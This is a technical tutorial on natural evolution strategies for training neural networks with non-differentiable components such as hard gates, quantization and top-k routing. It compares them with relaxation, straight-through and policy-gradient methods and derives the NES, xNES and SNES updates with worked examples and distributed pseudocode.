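# Natural evolution strategies for training neural networks with non-differentiable components

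## Why backpropagation stops at a hard decision

Natural evolution strategies are optimization algorithms that can train a neural network from scores alone. In each round, the algorithm makes many copies of the network, adds random noise to each copy's weights, measures how well each copy performs, and moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well. Most networks learn by backpropagation, which usually takes far less computation but needs a useful derivative at every step between a weight and the final error. Some networks contain steps that have no useful derivative, because they round a number, pick one option out of several, or drop an entry from memory.

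A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next.

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures error and falls as the network's output gets closer to the desired one. A common choice is the squared difference between the predicted and true values. Researchers working on evolution strategies usually flip the sign of the loss and call the result fitness, so higher is better.

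The gradient of the loss contains one derivative per weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of each derivative from its weight, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

One could estimate these derivatives by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network, but Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, point out that for N weights this costs N times as much as backpropagation. Backpropagation gets all the derivatives in one backward pass by applying the chain rule from the output towards the input. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, write the derivative for the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ as

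$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\cdot\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial a_i}\cdot\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial W_{ij}},$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's summed input and $y_i$ its output. The middle factor is the slope of the activation function. It multiplies everything that passes back through the unit, so a slope of zero there wipes out the signal for every weight whose only route to the loss runs through that unit.

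### A single gate

Suppose a gate with one weight $w$ outputs $h = 1$ if $w$ is above 0 and $h = 0$ otherwise. The correct output is 1, the loss is $(h-1)^2$, and $w$ is −0.3, so the gate outputs 0 and the loss is 1. Moving $w$ to −0.2 or −0.4 doesn't change the output, so the slope of $h$ with respect to $w$ is 0. The chain rule multiplies this slope by the slope of the loss with respect to $h$, which is −2, so the gradient is 0. Gradient descent therefore never moves $w$ from −0.3, although any positive value would bring the loss to 0.

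The slope is also zero everywhere above the threshold. At exactly $w = 0$ the output jumps and has no derivative, but a training run will almost never land on that point and would gain nothing from doing so. Bengio and colleagues write that "gradients can never flow" through a binary unit of this kind. They say this problem led the field to move from hard-threshold neurons to smooth sigmoid units in the 1980s.

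Backpropagation fails on a function that is flat nearly everywhere and changes only in jumps. Calling such a function "non-differentiable" is slightly misleading, because backpropagation can tolerate isolated points with no derivative. The rectifier, $\max(0, a)$, has no derivative at zero, yet Bengio and colleagues note that deep networks full of rectifiers train well. Its slope is 1 for all positive inputs, which lets enough signal through.

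### Where hard operations occur

A hard operation is any step in a network whose output jumps or stays flat as its input changes. The simplest is a threshold, and every unit in a spiking neural network has one. These networks imitate the all-or-nothing pulses of biological neurons and may use little power on special hardware. Each neuron fires when its internal voltage passes a set level. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) covers the same cases as the gate example above and connects them to the "dead neuron" problem, in which a neuron that never fires gets no correction that might make it fire.

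Rounding is a series of thresholds. Engineers quantize large models, storing their numbers as small integers, to save memory and computing time. *StableQAT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which is to divide by a step size, round to the nearest integer, and clip to the allowed range (−8 to 7 for signed 4-bit numbers). Rounding a finished model works at 8 bits, but accuracy drops sharply below 4, which is a reason to include the rounding during training. According to *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026), quantized activations make the loss piecewise constant in the weights, so the ordinary gradient is zero almost everywhere.

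Argmax, the operation of picking the highest-scoring option, extends the step function to more than two outcomes (*The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024). Its best-known use in language models is the mixture-of-experts layer, where a small router scores many sub-networks ("experts") and runs only the top $k$. The router still receives part of the gradient, because *ProbMoE* (2026) shows that its scores affect the output both through the mixing weights of the chosen experts, which are differentiable, and through the choice itself, which is not. Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, find that the same is true of systems that select documents for a language model to read, where the gradient adjusts the weights of items already selected but does not directly indicate which items to select. The missing part of the gradient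 matters more as the pool grows, since two experts out of eight make 28 possible subsets and eight out of 256 make about $4 \times 10^{14}$.

Decisions about what to keep in memory have the same structure. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, stores keys and values for past tokens in a KV cache, its working memory, which grows with the text. A system with fixed memory therefore has to discard entries. Keeping $k$ of $m$ entries is a top-$k$ selection, and a discarded entry no longer affects the output, so backpropagation provides no signal that it should have been kept.

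Calls to outside programs block the gradient for a different reason. A simulator, compiler or search engine returns a result without derivatives, even if it is smooth in places. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes this situation for agents acting in an environment, where the learner has no access to the rules that turn actions into outcomes and so cannot backpropagate through them.

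### Gradient-based workarounds

Three widely used families of methods allow gradient training in networks with hard decisions. Anyone arguing for evolution strategies has to compare them with these methods.

Relaxation replaces the hard operation by a smooth approximation during training and restores the hard version afterwards. For the gate, one could use a sigmoid curve $1/(1+e^{-w/\tau})$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how closely it resembles a step. At $w = -0.3$ and $\tau = 1$ the slope is a usable 0.24, but the soft gate outputs 0.43 where the real one outputs 0. At $\tau = 0.01$ the output is almost exactly right, and the slope has fallen to about $10^{-11}$. For a choice among several options, Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, use

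$$y_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}, \qquad s_i = g_i + \log \pi_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the noisy score of option $i$, $\pi_i$ is its probability and the $g_i$ are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution, a kind of noise for which picking the largest noisy score reproduces the intended probabilities. Low temperatures give nearly discrete choices with very noisy gradients. High temperatures give steady gradients for a blend of options that the finished network will never compute. In practice Jang and colleagues start high and cool down to a small value above zero.

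Relaxing a hard decision into a smooth one makes the network in training differ from the network in use. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) study this mismatch in logic gate networks, where each neuron must end up as one of 16 two-input logic gates. Training blends all 16, and switching to the single most probable gate can lower accuracy by about 3%. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) separates three possible problems: the trained soft network may fall short of the best soft network, the best soft network may differ from the best discrete one, and the conversion itself may change performance. Even a conversion that leaves performance unchanged may therefore not yield the best discrete network. The conversion loss can be very small, though. In *LILogic Net* (2025), it fell below 0.1 percentage points by the end of training, as each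 neuron's probability concentrated on one gate. Relaxation also adds computation. Smooth versions of rounding typically slow training three- to fivefold, according to Chen and colleagues, and a smooth top-$k$ typically has to run all the candidates, which defeats the purpose of a router.

The straight-through estimator keeps the hard operation in the forward pass and uses the derivative of a simpler function, often just 1, in the backward pass. Bengio and colleagues named it and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. It works on the gate, where the gradient becomes $-2 \times 1 = -2$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight goes from −0.3 to −0.1 to 0.1, and the gate opens. Researchers on spiking networks call the same technique a surrogate gradient.

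The straight-through estimator gets the size, and sometimes the direction, of the effect wrong. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) describe it as a first-order approximation, which takes the slope of the loss at the current choice and extends it in a straight line to the alternatives. For the gate, this predicts that opening will lower the loss by 2, when the true figure is 1. The sign is right with a single layer of hard units, but Bengio and colleagues could not guarantee this for more layers. The theory is still incomplete. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) finds a justification for surrogate gradients in networks whose neurons fire at random, but also finds that they are generally not the gradient of any loss. ReinMax is a more accurate estimator with lower bias, but it is noisier. In one test by Wang and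 Bui, its standard deviation was 7.4, against 2.7 for straight-through.

Straight-through training works much better in practice than the theory suggests. Bengio and colleagues tested several estimators on handwritten digits, with 2,000 hidden units behind gates that were open about 10% of the time. Straight-through training gave the lowest test error, 1.39%, against 1.89% for an unbiased estimator and 1.60% for ordinary rectifier gates. That experiment was small, but later work also supports the method. Yousefi and colleagues cut the conversion gap in their logic networks by 98% with straight-through training plus Gumbel noise. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) conjectures that the estimator is "sufficiently good" across many networks and datasets, but notes that weights can oscillate around rounding boundaries and slow training. Chen and colleagues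 report the worst instability at very low bit widths. It seems fair to treat straight-through training as the baseline that other methods should outperform wherever the rest of the network is differentiable.

Relaxation and straight-through estimation both need the derivative of the loss with respect to the decision, so neither works when the decision is passed to an outside program that returns a result but no derivatives.

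The policy gradient drops this requirement. The network samples its decision at random, and training adjusts the probabilities, which vary smoothly with the weights even though each decision is hard. Let the gate open with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, which is 0.43 at $w = -0.3$. The expected loss is then $1 - p$, with a slope of −0.24. Bengio and colleagues prove that $(h - p) \times L$ is an unbiased estimate of that slope. When the gate stays shut the estimate is −0.43, when it opens the estimate is 0, and the average over many samples is −0.24. The general form, known as REINFORCE, is

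$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f(z)] = \mathbb{E}[f(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)],$$

where $z$ is the sampled decision and $\theta$ stands for the parameters that set its probability. It uses the value of $f$ and never its derivative.

The policy-gradient estimate has high variance because a single loss serves as feedback for every decision in the network, so the feedback for each decision also depends on how the others happened to turn out. Jang and colleagues note that the variance grows linearly with the number of dimensions sampled. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average loss, reduces the noise without adding bias. Gong and colleagues also shrink the policy-gradient term by a factor $\lambda$ before adding it to the ordinary gradient, accepting some bias to reduce the noise further. Their best results came with $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, and their method beat those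 that omit or approximate the term by more than 20% in top-1 selection accuracy.

### Perturb, score, move

Evolution strategies also learn from scores, but they put the randomness in the weights. Suppose we make a hundred copies of the gate at $w = -0.3$, called offspring, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each one's weight. About 27 of the weights will land above zero, and those offspring will open the gate and get a better score. They all received positive noise, so a step towards the high scorers raises $w$. This doesn't require differentiating the gate, smoothing it or making it random. The noise must be large enough to carry some offspring over the threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.01, all hundred would score the same and the algorithm would learn nothing.

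Salimans and colleagues compare policy gradients, which add noise to the actions, with evolution strategies, which add noise to the parameters. In both, the only feedback is the outcome. One concern is that evolution strategies may require too much computation, since each evaluation of an offspring yields one number and a modern network may have billions of weights to adjust.

Evolution strategies are older than modern backpropagation. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced them in the 1960s and 1970s for engineering-style problems with many continuous variables. Their procedure scored a batch of candidates, kept the best, and mutated them slightly to produce the next batch. Over the following decades, researchers added ways to adapt the size and direction of the mutations, culminating in CMA-ES in 2001, which adapts the full shape of its search distribution, the probability distribution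 from which it draws new candidates.

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, considered these algorithms powerful but heuristic, with no clear derivation from first principles. Their approach, which dates from 2008, optimizes the search distribution itself. It estimates the direction in which the distribution's average fitness rises and steps that way, using the natural gradient to control the step size.

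Few people expected such methods to train deep networks until 2017, when Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Their results were competitive with standard reinforcement learning, and they wrote that they hoped to renew interest in this class of methods. *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (Le, 2026) lists some of the later work that followed from evolution strategies and related forward-only methods: fine-tuning of large language models, recurrent networks built on integers, and quantization-aware training without a backward pass.

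## How offspring fitness becomes a search direction

Natural evolution strategies score many noisy copies of a hard gate, use the scores to estimate the slope of the average fitness, and follow that slope. The average has a useful slope even though the fitness of a single hard gate does not.

### The smoothed objective

Let $f(w)$ be the fitness of a network with weights $w$, and let $p_\theta(w)$ be the search distribution, whose parameters $\theta$ set its centre and its spread. The smoothed objective is the average fitness over this distribution:

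$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p_\theta}[f(w)] = \int f(w)\,p_\theta(w)\,dw.$$

In the simplest case, the distribution is a Gaussian centred on the current weights $\mu$, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ (the perturbation size) for every weight. An offspring has weights $w = \mu + \sigma v$, where $v$ contains one independent standard normal number per weight.

The one-weight gate has fitness $f(w) = 1$ if $w > 0$ and 0 otherwise. With $\mu = -0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the unperturbed gate is shut and scores 0. An offspring's gate opens if its noise exceeds 0.5, which happens with probability 0.309, so the expected fitness $J$ is 0.309. In general, $J = \Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At $\mu = -0.5$, the slope of $J$ is 0.352, while the slope of $f$ is 0.

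$J$ is smooth because $\mu$ enters it only through the bell curve. The jump in $f$ stays at $w = 0$, so moving $\mu$ slides the bell curve across the jump and gradually changes the share of its area on the open side. Salimans and colleagues describe $J$ as a "Gaussian-blurred version of the original objective". $J$ is also smooth for far more complicated fitness functions. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) requires only that $f$ be measurable and integrable, which any bounded score from a real program should be.

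The curve looks much like the sigmoid that a relaxation would put in place of the gate, but each offspring still makes a hard decision, and only the average over offspring is smooth. Training still differs from use, because the finished network normally runs at $\mu$ without noise. At $\mu = 0.1$ the gate without noise is open and scores 1, yet $J$ is only 0.54, since nearly half the offspring fall below the threshold. Training therefore keeps increasing $\mu$, and by $\mu = 2$ about 98% of offspring open the gate.

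This preference for weights that tolerate noise is often desirable, but it can make the search miss good solutions. Suppose a network scores 1 only when one weight is inside a window 0.1 wide. With $\sigma = 1$, its average score is 0.04 even at the centre of the window, so a mediocre setting that scores 0.5 over a broad range has a much higher average.

### From scores to a gradient

To climb $J$, the algorithm needs its gradient, and one might expect this to require the gradient of $f$. The log-derivative identity avoids that. Wierstra and colleagues derive it as follows:

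$$\nabla_\theta J = \int f(w)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(w)\,dw = \int f(w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w)\big]\,p_\theta(w)\,dw = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p_\theta}\big[f(w)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w)\big].$$

The derivative moves inside the integral and acts only on the density, since $f(w)$ does not depend on $\theta$. The middle step uses $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$. The result is again an average over the search distribution, so the algorithm can estimate it from samples.

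This is the REINFORCE identity, applied to the weights instead of the decisions. A policy gradient requires backpropagation through the layers that produce the decision probabilities. In an evolution strategy, the user chooses the distribution, its log-derivative is a short formula, and the network can contain any components, differentiable or not. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) states the general rule that the estimator needs $f$ to exist but not to be continuous or differentiable. The identity also covers discrete variables, according to *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026), and *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies the method to search over integers.

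The identity holds only if the search distribution meets certain conditions. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example where it fails. If $x$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$ and $f(x) = x$, the average of $f$ is $\theta/2$, so the true slope is ½, but the log-derivative formula gives −½. The formula omits the effect of new values becoming possible as $\theta$ increases. A Gaussian avoids this problem because its density is positive everywhere, which is one reason it is a safe choice.

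For the Gaussian with a fixed $\sigma$, the log-density is a constant minus $\lVert w-\mu\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. Its derivative with respect to $\mu$ is $(w-\mu)/\sigma^2$, which equals $v/\sigma$. Substituting this into the identity gives

$$\nabla_\mu J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[v\,f(\mu+\sigma v)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,f(\mu+\sigma v_i)$$

for $N$ offspring. The algorithm multiplies each offspring's noise by its score, averages the results and divides by $\sigma$.

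Here is the calculation for the gate with four offspring, whose noise values are ±0.8 and ±0.2:

| Noise $v$ | Weight $-0.5 + v$ | Fitness | $v$ × fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The last column averages 0.2, which has the right sign but is smaller than the true slope of 0.352. With a learning rate of 1, the weight moves from −0.5 to −0.3, and the chance that an offspring opens the gate rises from 31% to 38%. With two such pairs of offspring, there is about a 15% chance that all four noise values are smaller than 0.5 in size, which leaves the weight unchanged.

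In a real network, the noise vector $v$ has one entry per weight, and a single score multiplies all of them. If an offspring does well, the update raises every weight that received positive noise, even where the change made no difference or did harm. These errors cancel only on average over many offspring, so the number of offspring matters a great deal.

### Antithetic pairs

The noise values in the table come in matched pairs of opposite sign. Salimans and colleagues always evaluate offspring in such antithetic pairs, one at $\mu + \sigma v$ and one at $\mu - \sigma v$. Together a pair contributes

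$$\frac{f(\mu+\sigma v) - f(\mu-\sigma v)}{2\sigma}\,v,$$

which is an ordinary two-sided finite difference along a randomly chosen direction. Whatever the two scores have in common drops out.

On the gate, pairing reduces the standard deviation of the four-offspring estimate from 0.30 to 0.24. The benefit can be far larger if we add 100 to every score, so that a shut gate scores 100 and an open one 101. The best direction doesn't change, but four independent offspring now give an estimate with a standard deviation of about 50, because each noise value is multiplied by 100 or more before averaging. Antithetic pairs give exactly the same estimate as before. However, four evaluations in pairs explore only two directions.

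Subtracting a baseline from the fitness, as in policy-gradient methods, addresses the same problem. The baseline adds no bias because the log-derivative averages to zero over the search distribution: $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w)] = \nabla_\theta \int p_\theta(w)\,dw = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$. Antithetic pairs make a baseline unnecessary for updating the centre, since their noise already sums to zero, but a baseline is still useful when the algorithm also adapts $\sigma$.

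### Ranks instead of raw scores

With raw scores, a single outlier can also determine the step, as when one offspring scores 1,000 and the rest score about 1. Changing the units of the score changes the size of the step. Schaul, Glasmachers and Schmidhuber (2011), in *High Dimensions and Heavy Tails for Natural Evolution Strategies*, warn that raw fitness makes the algorithm prone to getting stuck on plateaus and jumping over steep optima.

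Fitness shaping replaces each score by a utility that depends only on its rank. Wierstra and colleagues sort the $N$ offspring from best to worst and give the one in place $k$ the utility

$$u_k = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\ \log(\tfrac{N}{2}+1) - \log k\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max\!\big(0,\ \log(\tfrac{N}{2}+1) - \log j\big)} - \frac{1}{N}.$$

For four offspring, the utilities from best to worst are 0.48, 0.02, −0.25 and −0.25. They depend only on rank, so scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give the same utilities as scores of 1,000, 3, 2 and 1. The worse half of the offspring all get the same value. The utilities sum to zero, which gives them a built-in baseline. Wierstra and colleagues found that the exact formula mattered little as long as it used ranks and gave better offspring higher values. Salimans and colleagues report that ranking removes the influence of outliers and makes the algorithm less likely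 to fall into local optima early in training.

If the best offspring has a utility of 1, the others have 0, and the step is a full $\sigma v$, the new centre is the best offspring. *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (Lenc, Elsen and colleagues, 2019) points out that this is a classic evolution strategy. Natural evolution strategies usually take a weighted average over the population instead.

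Ranking was originally a heuristic added to the derivation. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) later gave it a firmer basis by defining the objective from the start through quantiles, which measure how good a score is relative to other scores under the current search distribution. Estimating these quantiles from samples gives the rank-based utilities.

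Once fitness is replaced by ranks, the algorithm no longer climbs $J$. If a change to the weights improves the score by 1 in most offspring and lowers it by 100 in a few, average fitness falls, but most of the changed offspring move up in the ranking. Ranks can therefore favour a change that lowers $J$, which matters when failures are rare but severe.

Hard operations can also produce many ties in fitness. In the gate example, three of the four offspring score 0. A program that breaks ties by list order would assign different utilities to these three, even though their scores are equal. Giving each the average of the tied utilities avoids this. A finer score also helps, where one exists. Lenc and colleagues trained image classifiers on the log-likelihood of the correct labels because accuracy on a small batch takes only a limited number of values and worked less well.

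### The natural gradient

So far $\sigma$ has stayed fixed. A search would ideally take large steps early on and small ones near an optimum, which means adapting $\sigma$ as well as $\mu$. The log-derivative identity covers both. For a single weight,

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \mu} = \frac{v}{\sigma}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \sigma} = \frac{v^2-1}{\sigma}.$$

Both have $\sigma$ in the denominator, which makes the search unstable. The search has to shrink $\sigma$ to settle on an optimum, but its steps grow as $\sigma$ shrinks. At $\sigma = 0.01$, with scores around 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, a typical offspring would move the centre by about 1, which is a hundred times the width of the search distribution. When $\sigma$ is large, the steps are tiny. Wierstra and colleagues demonstrated the instability by minimizing $z^2$, a very simple function, with ten offspring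 per generation and a small learning rate. Over 1,000 runs, the median run failed to locate the minimum precisely.

The plain gradient measures a step by how much $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change. Moving the centre by 0.1 hardly alters a distribution of width 1, but it leaves a distribution of width 0.01 with almost no overlap with its old position. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, equals $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ for a shift of $\delta$, which is 0.005 for the wide distribution and 50 for the narrow one.

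Among all small steps that change the distribution by the same divergence, the natural gradient points along the one that raises $J$ the most. For a small step $\delta\theta$ the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\,\delta\theta^\top F\,\delta\theta$, where

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w)\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w)^\top\big]$$

is the Fisher information matrix. Maximizing the first-order gain in $J$ under this constraint gives

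$$\tilde\nabla_\theta J = F^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta J.$$

The result is the same whether one describes the spread by $\sigma$, $\sigma^2$ or $\log\sigma$. Ollivier and colleagues note that the Fisher matrix is essentially the only choice with this property.

For the centre of a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions, $F$ is the average of $vv^\top/\sigma^2$, which is the identity matrix divided by $\sigma^2$. Inverting it multiplies the plain gradient by $\sigma^2$:

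$$\tilde\nabla_\mu J = \sigma^2\,\nabla_\mu J = \sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v\,f(\mu+\sigma v)\big].$$

With the natural gradient, steps shrink as the search distribution narrows, whereas with the plain gradient they grow. For the spread $\sigma$ of a single weight, the Fisher value is $2/\sigma^2$ and the natural gradient is $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(v^2-1)f]$, so $\sigma$ changes in proportion to its current value. The spread grows when offspring far from the centre do well and shrinks when those close to the centre do well.

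The four gate offspring show why a baseline matters here. With $\mu = -0.5$, the search should widen because a wider distribution puts more offspring past the threshold, and the true average of $(v^2-1)f$ is positive, at 0.176. But the only offspring that scored had $v = 0.8$ and $v^2 - 1 = -0.36$, so the raw estimate is −0.36/4 = −0.09 and the search would narrow. Antithetic pairs don't help, because $v^2$ is the same for both members. Subtracting the mean score of 0.25 from all four scores changes the estimate to +0.075, which has the right sign.

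### Fixing the perturbation size

The most widely imitated version, by Salimans and colleagues, keeps $\sigma$ fixed. They saw no benefit from adapting it and chose its value before training. *Importance mixing* (2018) describes their method as updating only the mean, by the plain gradient. Sarkar and colleagues also fix $\sigma$, and *Non-linear PCA via Evolution Strategies* (2026) still does.

With $\sigma$ fixed and equal for all weights, the natural gradient with respect to the mean is the plain gradient times $\sigma^2$. Lenc and colleagues write that the two coincide, which is true of their direction, and the learning rate can absorb the factor. The 2017 algorithm is therefore a natural evolution strategy in its estimator and history, but it drops the adaptation of the search distribution that the natural gradient was meant to stabilize.

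The factor of $\sigma$ matters when comparing published settings. Salimans and colleagues divide the average by $\sigma$, the pseudocode of Sarkar and colleagues omits the division, and a natural-gradient step multiplies the average by $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.1$, learning rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, respectively, produce the same step in these three conventions.

### Learning the shape of the search distribution

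A single $\sigma$ gives every weight the same spread. A full covariance matrix $\Sigma$ can give each weight its own spread and record which weights should change together. *Theoretical Foundation for CMA-ES from Information Geometry Perspective* (Akimoto, Nagata and colleagues, 2012) shows that the plain gradient for $\mu$ weights each offspring's score by $\Sigma^{-1}(w-\mu)$, while the natural gradient weights it by $w-\mu$, which avoids the inverse.

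Updating $\Sigma$ is harder. For $d$ weights, the covariance has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries, so the Fisher matrix has on the order of $d^4$ entries, and inverting it directly takes on the order of $d^6$ operations. A step may also produce a matrix that is not a valid covariance, the equivalent of a negative variance.

Glasmachers, Schaul and colleagues, in *Exponential Natural Evolution Strategies*, solve both problems with an algorithm called xNES. They write $\Sigma = AA^\top$ and create offspring as $w_k = \mu + A v_k$. In each generation they switch to coordinates in which the current search distribution is a standard normal. The Fisher matrix in those coordinates is the identity, so there is nothing to invert. They then apply the update to the spread through a matrix exponential, which always yields a valid covariance. With utilities in place of scores, the updates are

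$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \eta_\mu\,A\sum_{k} u_k v_k, \qquad A \leftarrow A\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta_A}{2}\sum_{k} u_k\,(v_k v_k^\top - I)\Big),$$

where $\eta_\mu$ and $\eta_A$ are learning rates. If the best offspring tend to lie far out along some direction, $v_k v_k^\top - I$ is positive along it and the distribution stretches that way. The full algorithm splits $A$ into an overall size and a shape, so that each can have its own learning rate. The cost per update falls from order $d^6$ to order $d^3$.

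That is still far too much for a large network. With a million weights, the covariance matrix has $5\times 10^{11}$ entries and would take about two terabytes to store. Estimating that many numbers from a limited set of scores would also force the algorithm to learn very slowly. Schaul and colleagues therefore restrict the covariance to its diagonal, which leaves one $\sigma$ per weight and no correlations. The updates of this separable NES, or SNES, are

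$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \eta_\mu\,\sigma \odot \sum_{k} u_k v_k, \qquad \sigma \leftarrow \sigma \odot \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta_\sigma}{2}\sum_{k} u_k\,(v_k^2 - 1)\Big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry and the square also applies to each entry separately. Time and memory now grow in proportion to $d$. Having fewer numbers to estimate also allows a learning rate for the spread that is larger by a factor of $d/3$. With 1,000 weights, the default is about 0.063 for SNES and 0.00019 for the shape matrix in xNES.

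SNES does not track correlations between weights, so it cannot follow a narrow ridge that runs diagonally across several of them. Wierstra and colleagues found that this did no harm in one small test, where a recurrent network had to balance two poles on a cart without velocity inputs. With only four weights to learn, xNES and SNES both needed about half as many evaluations as the best earlier method, which had a median of 410. As the network grew towards 1,120 weights, SNES overtook xNES even in number of evaluations, and xNES became too slow to finish within the one-hour limit. They conjecture that the same holds for most network-training problems, because a large network has many equally good solutions and a search can reach some of them without tracking correlations. The networks in this test were tiny by current standards, so the test is weak evidence about large ones.

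*A Linear Time Natural Evolution Strategy for Non-Separable Functions* (Sun, Gomez and colleagues, 2011) takes an intermediate approach, approximating the covariance with a low-rank matrix. This keeps the computation linear in $d$ while capturing some of the correlation. Schaul and colleagues also tried Cauchy noise, which occasionally produces enormous jumps. They recommend it for a search that keeps only the best point found so far, because averaging over a population would dilute a lucky jump out of a poor region.

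### The link to CMA-ES

The designers of CMA-ES had arrived at a similar algorithm by a different route. CMA-ES moves the mean to a weighted average of the best offspring and adjusts the covariance so that steps like the successful ones become more likely. Akimoto and colleagues stripped it down to those two rules:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \eta_\mu \sum_k u_k\,(w_k - \mu), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma + \eta_\Sigma \sum_k u_k\,\big[(w_k-\mu)(w_k-\mu)^\top - \Sigma\big].$$

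"Bidirectional Relation between CMA Evolution Strategies and Natural Evolution Strategies" proves that the mean and rank-$\mu$ covariance updates in CMA-ES have the same form as sampled natural-gradient steps on the smoothed objective. The match is exact when the weights are $f(w_k)/N$ and the mean and covariance learning rates are equal. Glasmachers and colleagues derived the same rule from xNES by replacing the matrix exponential $\exp(M)$ with its first-order approximation $I + M$.

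The complete algorithms still differ because CMA-ES also keeps evolution paths, which are running records of recent moves of the mean. If successive moves point the same way, CMA-ES lengthens its steps. The natural-gradient derivation does not produce these records, which help most with small populations. Both algorithms use one learning rate for the mean and another for the covariance, so neither strictly follows the natural gradient. In *A CMA-ES with Multiplicative Covariance Matrix Updates*, Krause and Glasmachers brought the exponential update from xNES into CMA-ES.

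xNES has a cleaner derivation than CMA-ES, but it is not the better optimizer. Wierstra and colleagues compared a version of xNES that tunes its own learning rate with a leading variant of CMA-ES on standard test functions. The two performed similarly on many functions, but xNES was significantly better on 6 and worse on 18. The theory seems mainly useful for explaining why CMA-ES works and for deriving simpler relatives, such as SNES, that can handle many more weights.

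### Sharing seeds instead of gradients

No offspring's score depends on any other offspring, so many machines can evaluate one generation in parallel. To compute the update, they then have to combine the scores with every offspring's noise vector, which is as long as the list of weights. Salimans and colleagues avoid sending these vectors by using shared random seeds. A computer's random numbers come from a deterministic generator that starts from a seed, so any machine that has the seed can recreate the noise exactly. If every machine has all the seeds, the machines only have to exchange scores. For a network with a million weights at four bytes each, a gradient takes up four megabytes and a score four bytes.

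The following pseudocode combines fixed $\sigma$, antithetic pairs, ranking and shared seeds. Every worker runs the same program.

```
given: weights μ, perturbation size σ, learning rate α,
       number of pairs P, shared seed s

for generation t = 1, 2, 3, ...

    # 1. Evaluate: the workers divide the P pairs among themselves
    for each pair p assigned to this worker:
        v        = gaussian_noise(seed = (s, t, p))
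        plus[p]  = fitness(μ + σ·v)
        minus[p] = fitness(μ − σ·v)

    # 2. Communicate: scores only
    send own scores to all other workers and receive theirs

    # 3. Update: the same calculation on every worker
    rank all 2P scores and convert them to utilities
    g = 0
    for p = 1 to P:
        v = gaussian_noise(seed = (s, t, p))     # recreated, not received
        g = g + (utility_plus[p] − utility_minus[p])·v
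    μ = μ + α·g          # α absorbs the constant factors of σ and P
```

All workers start from the same weights and compute the same update, so their copies of $\mu$ stay identical and the workers don't need to send weights either. The network's non-differentiable operations occur only inside `fitness`, which runs the network forwards and returns a number.

In supervised training, computing `fitness` also requires a batch of examples. All offspring can share the same batch, so that their scores differ only because of their weights, or they can get different batches, which cover more data. Lenc and colleagues found that different batches worked better on handwritten digits, but that using the same batch was important on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs. They suspect that different batches made the scores too noisy on the harder task.

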